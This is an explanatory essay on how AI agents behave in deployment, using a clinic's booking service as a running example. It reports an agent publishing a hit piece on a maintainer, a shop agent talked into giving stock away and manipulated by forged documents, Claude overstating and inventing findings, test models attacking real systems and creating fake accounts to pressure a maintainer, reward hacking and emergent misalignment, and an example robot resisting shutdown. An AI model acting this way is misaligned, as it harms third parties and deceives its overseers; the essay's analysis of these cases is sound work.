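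Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave employees 25% off when nearly all its customers were employees, and Claudius agreed that this was a problem. It announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025), used newer Claude models, gave the agent better records of costs and customers, and added a second agent to manage it. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. The manager was of limited use because it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

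Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried hard to break a similar machine. They used forged board documents to overrule the manager and got most of the stock for free. Because they were trying to cause trouble, the result is little evidence of how ordinary shoppers would behave, but it does show that a rule is weak when its only protection is a model that people can argue with. The clinic's deposit rule should be in ordinary code, which no patient can persuade, and a person should decide on exceptions.

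In 2026 Andon Labs went further and put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop with human staff. Such an agent has to deal with employees as well as customers, and a bad decision about someone's shifts matters more than pricing a product too low.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change. The maintainers wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution, and they had set that easy task aside for newcomers to learn on.

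The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent had searched his earlier work for signs of hypocrisy, and that it blamed the refusal on prejudice and insecurity. The agent later posted an apology.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the attack. But the operator had given it a personality description that encouraged strong opinions, and had told it not to back down. Outsiders can't fully check this account, so it remains uncertain how much of the idea came from the model.

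The post was fluent and some readers took the agent's side, but it had no chance of getting the code into matplotlib. The agent treated the refusal as a dispute about code quality, when the task was valuable to the project mainly because a beginner could do it. The agent also failed to account for how a public accusation would affect a volunteer and how other maintainers would react.

The clinic could run into a less obvious version of this problem. If a man posts an angry review about losing his deposit, an agent might reply with the dates of the three appointments he missed. Even if every date were correct, the reply would publicly reveal that he is a patient there.

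### Whether understanding matters

Cases like these lend some support to the view that producing fluent text is different from understanding people. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a well-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that meaning connects words to what a speaker intends, and that a system trained only on words has no access to those intentions. For example, a model may have been trained on many complaints about lost deposits, but it has no experience of needing the money.

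The usual reply goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of what they can do in conversation. The clinic doesn't examine a receptionist's inner life before hiring her, and it doesn't need to examine the software's if patients get the right appointments and feel well treated. Current models also learn from images and from feedback on completed tasks, so Bender and Koller's premise no longer quite describes them.

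If the sceptics are right, agents should do well in situations similar to ones people have often written about and fail abruptly in others, and training on more text shouldn't help much. People who judge agents by their behaviour don't have to predict where agents will fail, but they usually expect practice and feedback to reduce failures, whatever is going on inside the model.

The rise from 61% to 92% on the shop tasks fits the more optimistic expectation. The lower scores with real people are a problem for anyone who measured conduct only in simulations, but they don't show that the agents understand nothing. Claudius's discounts best support the sceptics' view, because the agent could state the problem clearly and then carry on as before. But people do that too, and better models and procedures made the shop profitable in most weeks.

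The disagreement matters most to the clinic when it decides how far to trust the service with messages unlike any it has tested. To get some evidence before going live, reception could collect fifty ordinary replies and fifty strange ones from the past year, such as a daughter's reply that her mother had died. The service and a receptionist would each draft answers, and another staff member would judge them without knowing which was which. If the service did as well as the receptionist on the ordinary replies but much worse on the strange ones, the clinic should send anything unusual to a person.

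## What malicious intent adds, and whether harm needs it

An operator's purpose is evidently a poor guide to what a program will do. ChaosGPT's operator told it to destroy humanity, and it posted two tweets. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare website was only researching medical spending. Neither the operator's purpose nor the program's effect is enough to determine what the model itself represents or aims at, which is the hardest question to answer.

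### One program, two operators

The clinic's original deposit rule relies on delivery reports, so some patients will lose their money without having seen the warning. A dishonest operator could choose the rule for that reason, but an honest manager could also approve it without considering that a message may be delivered to an old phone in a drawer.

The two programs would be identical, so a reviewer who read every file couldn't tell which operator had ordered which. The settings wouldn't help much either, because the account number for deposits doesn't show whether the account belongs to a clinic or to somebody who has copied a clinic's name and leaflet.

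Code sometimes reveals its operator's intent. A line that skips the warning for patients over 80 would be hard to explain innocently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case, in which a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the operator had its warrant requirement removed. Even in this case, the missing check was the clearest sign of the platform's purpose, and much of the remaining code may look like ordinary telecoms software.

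### A definition of intention

We need a definition of intention to say exactly how the clinic's two operators differ. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that applies to both people and machines. By this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

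In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

The full definition has to deal with chance and with agents that have several reasons at once. Its main condition is:

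E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]

Here π is the policy the agent followed (its rule for choosing what to do), and π̂ is an alternative policy. ΣU is the total of everything the agent values, and E is the average over what might happen. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is a set of situations (not the assumptions about the world that W stood for earlier). The subscript on the right means that, in the situations in W, the outcomes in Y stay as they would have been under π. The condition holds if π̂ would have been at least as good for the agent with those outcomes guaranteed. Y and W must also contain nothing unnecessary, which keeps Alice's car out of Bob's intentions.

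Suppose the clinic's alternative is the safer rule, which keeps a deposit only if the patient has replied to the warning. Chasing replies takes £100 of staff time a month. The simple rule saves that time, but it also charges some patients who never saw the warning. The dishonest operator values those charges at the £200 a month they bring in. The manager counts them as a loss of £50, because angry patients cost the clinic more than it gains. With the reply rule as zero, each operator would value the possibilities like this:

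| What happens | Manager | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | £50 | £300 |
| Reply rule | £0 | £0 |
| Reply rule, but the staff time is saved anyway | £100 | £100 |
| Reply rule, but unwarned patients are charged anyway | −£50 | £200 |
| Reply rule, but both happen anyway | £50 | £300 |

For the manager, guaranteeing the saved staff time makes the reply rule at least as good as the simple one (£100 against £50). Saving time was therefore the manager's only reason, and charging unwarned patients was a side effect. For the dishonest operator, guaranteeing either outcome alone doesn't bring the reply rule up to £300, but guaranteeing both does, so by the definition that operator intended both.

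The numbers come from the operators' preferences, and none of them appears in the program.

### Blame without intention

If somebody tells the manager about the unread warnings and the manager keeps the rule anyway, the charges are still unintended by this definition, though most of us would blame the manager. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent, a broader legal concept that covers nearly certain side effects.

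Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame separately. Their degree of blame for a bad outcome starts with δ, the amount by which the chosen action made the outcome more likely than an alternative would have. They then reduce it if the alternative would have cost more:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

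Whoever is judging picks N, and a larger N gives cost less weight. Suppose the chance that at least one unwarned patient loses a deposit this year is 99% under the simple rule and 20% under the reply rule, so δ, the difference, is 0.79. The reply rule costs £1,200 a year more. If N is £12,000, that is a tenth of N, so the manager's degree of blame is 0.79 × 0.9, or about 0.71 out of 1.

The probabilities need not be the ones the manager had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe but was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge the doctor by the information in those warnings. A manager who never asked what "delivered" means is in a similar position.

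### Testing a machine for intention

A language model's own account of its preferences can't be trusted, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intent. They guarantee the outcome the system may be aiming for and see whether it then acts differently. They asked GPT-4 whether somebody who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

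Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, but a naive reading of the change in its behaviour is that it had intended to teach the user. With a language model, it's hard to guarantee an outcome without also giving the model new information.

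The definition doesn't require ill will. If a robot has to fetch coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off first, it intends to stay on, because staying on is a step towards getting the coffee. The agent on the Medicare site probably intended to get into the server in the same sense, because it would have had no reason to try if the statistics it was looking for had been public. It could have intended the break-in as a step towards an answer without wishing to hurt Medicare.

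### Rules that a machine doesn't notice

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in his 2021 essay *When AIs Start Hacking* that a machine could cheat without knowing it. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed engines to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. A person who designed that software would have to understand that it was a cheat, but an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without knowing that it harmed anyone or broke the law.

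The argument depends on goals always being incomplete. No one can list everything they don't want, so a system that searches widely enough will find solutions that meet the goal as stated but defeat its purpose. Schneier mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back to detect bumps.

Schneier expected this mainly where people could state the rules, the goal and the feedback precisely, as in games or perhaps the tax code. He thought ambiguity would protect most other systems for a while. Language models have weakened that protection because they can work from ordinary instructions.

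Current models are trained on a great deal of text about Volkswagen and can explain what was wrong with the engines. A model may therefore break a rule it can describe, so it is no longer safe to assume that a system breaks rules only because it has no concept of wrongdoing.

### The same code with a reason attached

Experimental evidence suggests that models connect code with the purpose behind it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied, or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

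Training on secure answers to the same requests didn't do this, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Because the insecure answers were identical in both cases, the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant looks malicious when it hands over a hidden flaw unasked, but not when it supplies a flawed example for a class.

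The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both very large. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A company that trains a coding model on its own old and careless code should probably test for the effect, but needn't assume it is there.

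Giving an innocent reason for the insecure code reduces misalignment, but later work found that it doesn't always remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with educational requests. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they worded the questions to resemble the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o showed little of the effect, with a rate of 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which the model trained on the educational version was measurably worse than the original model, but better than the one trained with no reason given.

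It also seems to matter whether the model encounters the reason in its training prompts or in documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned in general. If the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models ended up about as well behaved as ones that had never learned to hack. When the researchers tried to instil the same idea through documents, the model would defend it, even in a debate, but this did not prevent the misalignment.

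Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. A common explanation is that the training brings out a malicious character the model had already learned from the text it was first trained on. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this treats a model too much like a person, and looks for the cause in how the training examples relate to what the model has already learned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question is still open, partly because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

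The experiments show that a model can learn from the reason given for a piece of code as well as from the code itself, but not that a model intends harm when it writes insecure code. The clinic's builder may leave a flaw in the sign-in page only because it has seen many flawed sign-in pages.

### Could it, how well, and does anyone?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about deliberate misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful thing, performance is how well it does so compared with other methods, and observed use is whether people actually use it that way. A single demonstration establishes plausibility, but criminals may still prefer a cheaper method they already know.

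Plausibility is also hard to rule out. If testers fail to get a model to do something, a better prompt or an extra tool may succeed next week. For attacks on computers, though, the question is settled, and the useful measurements are of performance. (The phishing experiments are of this kind too.)

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make its model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. That score is still far above the previous model's 33%. Most of the skill evidently survives without the removed material, presumably because attacking software draws on the same abilities as writing and repairing it.

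Moonshot later published the model's weights, the files needed to run it. After that, no company could ban anyone from using the model, and someone with enough skill could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Removing data has an advantage over account bans because every copy of the files includes the change, but it isn't permanent.

### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of observed use. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

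Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided what to take at the end. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators had disguised their purpose, and each small task looked legitimate by itself.

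Claude also slowed the group down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. Some of the credentials it reported didn't work, and some of its important discoveries were already public. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, in part because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other defenders check it. The 80–90% figure is an estimate that Anthropic inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, and it excludes the work of building the framework that directed Claude. I see no good reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but outsiders can't verify how independent Claude was.

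### The reports of 2026

Anthropic has since published much more, including technical traces for several of its newer cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, but those accounts tended to be the most dangerous. The share of accounts the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

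Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add their scores instead, because multiplying would assign no risk to a beginner who meant no harm but accidentally produced a working, self-spreading attack program.

Anthropic's September report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose them because they were notable, so they don't indicate what typical misuse looks like:

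| Operator and purpose | Part played by Claude | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist, attacking European political groups | Agents did much of the work with little supervision | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist, seeking an unreleased Claude model | Agents attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days | Never reached the model |
| A French advertising agency, selling political influence | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers |
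| A group in Yemen, developing guided weapons | Wrote guidance software | A test firing apparently failed |
| The consultant in Mali | Did most of the engineering | The platform kept running after the ban |

The activist, working alone, succeeded against a third of the targets, which seems to be a higher rate than the espionage group managed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company.

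In the most autonomous cases, agents ran for hours or days with little supervision, but people still picked the targets and decided how to profit. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Claude refused most reliably when the purpose was obvious. It turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but refused less often when the operator broke the work into smaller pieces. Claude also refused to profile people or write propaganda for two Iranian surveillance units, but it did much of the programming for their surveillance tools. A model that sees only a request for a database form has the same problem as the reviewer of the clinic's deposit rule.

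### Operators who try again

Malicious operators have a reason to keep trying when something blocks them. When security products detected one Russian espionage group's tools, its agents rebuilt them until they escaped detection. The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model. The group behind the failed test in Yemen returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

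The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had no such interest in the deletion. If its token had been unable to delete anything, the agent would presumably have tried some other repair, whereas a thief would have looked for another way to reach the data.

Persistence doesn't prove malice, however, because agents with innocent tasks also work around obstacles, as Claude models did on real websites. The clinic can use the same basic safeguards in both cases, but against a thief it also needs someone to notice repeated failed attempts and respond.

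### Attacks that nobody wanted

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The testers had no wish to harm anyone outside the test, and they had given the models false information. In its September assessment, Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Other companies have had similar trouble, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

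A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went further. With internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

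The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often. Yet when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Mythos 5 therefore attacked even though it could describe the harm, unlike Schneier's imaginary engine designer, which cheats because it has no idea of the harm.

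The model may not have believed what the institute told it, since a model in a test has some reason to suspect that a "real person" is made up. That would make its behaviour easier to understand but no safer, because a model that mistakes a real person for a fictional one will attack somebody real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement would remain in work they took to be real.

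## Judging how much of the job was done without people

In most of these incidents, nobody was watching the agent closely. Companies that sell coding agents present this lack of supervision as an achievement. In January 2026, Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". He said the agents had run for a week without human intervention, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

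A claim that AI agents worked for a week without human help can be true and still leave out most of what people did. People chose the project, designed the system that ran the agents, and decided when the result was worth announcing.

### Seven questions about a claim

Suppose a contractor tells the clinic's manager that an AI built and deployed the booking service by itself. The manager could ask:

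1. Who set the requirements? If the contractor spent three days at reception and wrote a detailed brief, a person had done much of the hardest work before the AI started.
2. What code and tests already existed? An agent that can compare its program with a finished one has a much easier job than an agent that has to work out the right answers.
3. Who held the accounts? Somebody signed in, accepted the terms and supplied the card.
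4. How many attempts were there? If a build succeeds one time in ten, a company that tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success to announce.
5. Who intervened, and when? Even a short message counts, since one line of advice doubled a score in Sierra's phone-company experiment. People also intervene between runs, by changing the instructions or adding tests, and an account of one uninterrupted run leaves that out.
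6. Did real users rely on the result? A demonstration only shows that the program works on inputs its owner chose.
7. Who repairs it? If the contractor comes in every Monday to fix the service, the AI may have built it but doesn't keep it running.

It's useful to ask what would have happened without each person's contribution and who else could have made it. The answers don't add up to a percentage, but they are more informative than a count of lines of code, which would give the AI nearly all the credit because people's contributions are usually short. The service wouldn't exist without the contractor's card, but anybody could have supplied one. Only someone who had talked to reception could have written the brief, and the service would charge the wrong patients without it.

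### A compiler with an answer to check against

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reports that 16 AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, without internet access. Using the model cost just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's time. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

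Carlini spent most of that time on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. This included finding good test suites, watching for the agents' mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop that.

When the agents worked on compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, a long-established free compiler. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test gave some of those files back to GCC until it had narrowed down the fault, so different agents could fix bugs in different files. The method was clever, but it depended on people having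 already written a correct compiler, and the clinic has no correct booking service to compare with.

The compiler relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that step is too big. Its assembler and linker, which do the last stages of the translation, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded. InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), seems about right.

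Outside experts could examine this build because Anthropic published the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that as AI automates writing code, designing and maintaining it become more important.

### A product with users

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the second build, a product that a team at OpenAI made without typing any code. From late August 2025, the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code, hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the build took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by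 hand, but nobody built a version by hand to compare.

The engineers decided what to build next, turned users' feedback into criteria that a change had to meet, and checked the results. When Codex failed, they looked for a missing tool or document and had Codex add it. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", because Codex copied poor patterns already in the code. They later wrote their standards into the project and set up background agents to correct most departures from them.

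Codex can now fix a bug from a single prompt, recording videos of the fault and the repair, and it asks a person only when it needs human judgement. Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect this without a similar investment.

This is the best of the three cases for studying deployment, because the product has been through releases, breakdowns and repairs. It is also the hardest to check, because Lopopolo doesn't name the product, give the cost of running the models or list the remaining faults. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the account, since it sells Codex.

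### The browser

Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once, writing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. At the compiler's average price per token, a trillion tokens would cost about $9 million. Cursor may have paid far less, since prices vary widely, but the browser was clearly a much larger project than the compiler.

Cursor had failures before the uninterrupted week. According to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, it first tried a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it, so Cursor then designed a system with separate roles. Some agents planned, others carried out the tasks, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

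Willison had expected somebody to build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought the "cheat code" would be the existing conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows published web standards. The resulting browser had visible faults. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) mentions a garbled tab name and, on Google's home page, buttons without their proper styling and a huge plus icon near the search button.

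| | C compiler | OpenAI's product | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100,000 lines | About a million lines | Over a million lines |
| Cost | Nearly $20,000, plus one researcher's time | Three to seven engineers for five months, plus the models | Trillions of tokens, plus staff time |
| Requirements | The researcher | The engineers, partly from users' feedback | Cursor's staff and public web standards |
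| Existing code and tests | Test suites and GCC | A few templates | Public conformance suites exist |
| Accounts | The program needs none | OpenAI's | The program needs none |
| Attempts | Earlier Claude models fell short | One reported | Single-agent attempts failed |
| Interventions | New tests and checks during the build | Continual direction | None during the week, by Cursor's account |
| Users | None reported | Hundreds | None reported |
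| Known defects | Relies on GCC for one step, slow output | Poor patterns spread through the code | Display faults |
| Repairs | Agents, with limited success | Agents, directed by engineers | None reported |

The clinic's service is most like OpenAI's product, because its users will keep wanting changes. OpenAI's product also had the most people working on it. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference in staffing makes sense, because public standards define what a correct compiler or browser does, while the OpenAI team had to keep finding out what its users wanted.

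### How long a task an agent can finish

A company chooses which of its builds to publish, so agents' results on a fixed set of tasks are also useful evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself can run.

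METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, takes an average of the successful times, and has each agent try every task six times. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the curve to the results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A larger β makes the chance fall faster as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve passes 0.8, is h / 4^(1/β).

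In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The uncertainty was large, with a range of 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon. A single curve through both central estimates would have a β of 2/3 and give a 95% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of 44 seconds. The curve may well be wrong that far out, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one. But the calculation shows why the 12-hour figure is a poor guide to how well models do work that has to be right nearly every time.

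The newest estimates are higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about six and a half months over its whole record, so progress seems to have sped up.

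The exact horizons are doubtful, partly because they can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

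Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

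METR also points out that most of its tasks, unlike much ordinary work, are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that software can check. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster. A "week-long" task by METR's measure might take the clinic's regular programmer two days, and it would not require asking the manager any questions.

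### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to how a client would judge the work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

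The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise comes from the harness, which now includes a critic agent that sends poor work back for revision. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, would probably do better.

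One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, and a client who looked at nothing else might have paid for the work. But GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block.

AI judges are too generous in the same way. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which agents still do badly. So if a company says that an AI approved its AI's work, the clinic should ask whether a person has looked at the work too.

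Time horizons don't predict success on this index. The agents did no worse, and possibly slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a musician but still too hard for the models, while some coding jobs that take people a long time take the models minutes. So estimating that the clinic's service would take a person three weeks doesn't tell us how likely an agent is to succeed.

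Most of the index isn't software, so 15.8% is a poor estimate for a booking service. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI can do a whole profession. A freelance project also ends at delivery, so the index doesn't measure who keeps the result working afterwards.

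### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone else. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Readers need both facts to judge how much of the work was automated, because the first alone would make it seem nearly automatic and the second alone might suggest that AI did very little.

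OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes a similar division of labour. It says the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. In November, the company reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the rate was 79% for checking on model training, but that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

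These rates are well below what METR's horizons would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time inside these companies with estimates of METR's horizon for similar models. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They are based partly on the models' scores on other benchmarks, so errors in the estimates may explain some of the gap. Differences in human completion times must also explain some of it, because an employee who knows the project finishes a given job faster than METR's newcomers would. Neither seems likely to explain a factor of 33, so everyday work is probably much harder for agents than METR's tasks.

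The companies reported all these figures about their own products, and it's not obvious whether the figures overstate or understate how much the AI did without people. A company that sells coding agents gains customers by making them sound independent. But fears that AI might soon improve itself without people have also given the companies a reason to emphasise that people are in charge. Outsiders can't check either kind of claim without knowing what the companies counted as a task, a change or a human contribution.

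### Access or reliability

People who work with agents disagree about why so much human work remains. Some think the models already have most of the ability they need but are held back by limited access and by existing habits and institutions. Lopopolo says the OpenAI team's early progress was slow "not because Codex was incapable, but because the environment was underspecified". Codex had no access to decisions that people had made in chat threads or kept in their heads. Once the engineers had written those decisions down and given Codex a browser and the system's logs, it could do more of the work. Stripe's Banna made a related point about accounts and credentials. If they are right, the clinic mostly needs to put its rules in writing and give the agent suitable access.

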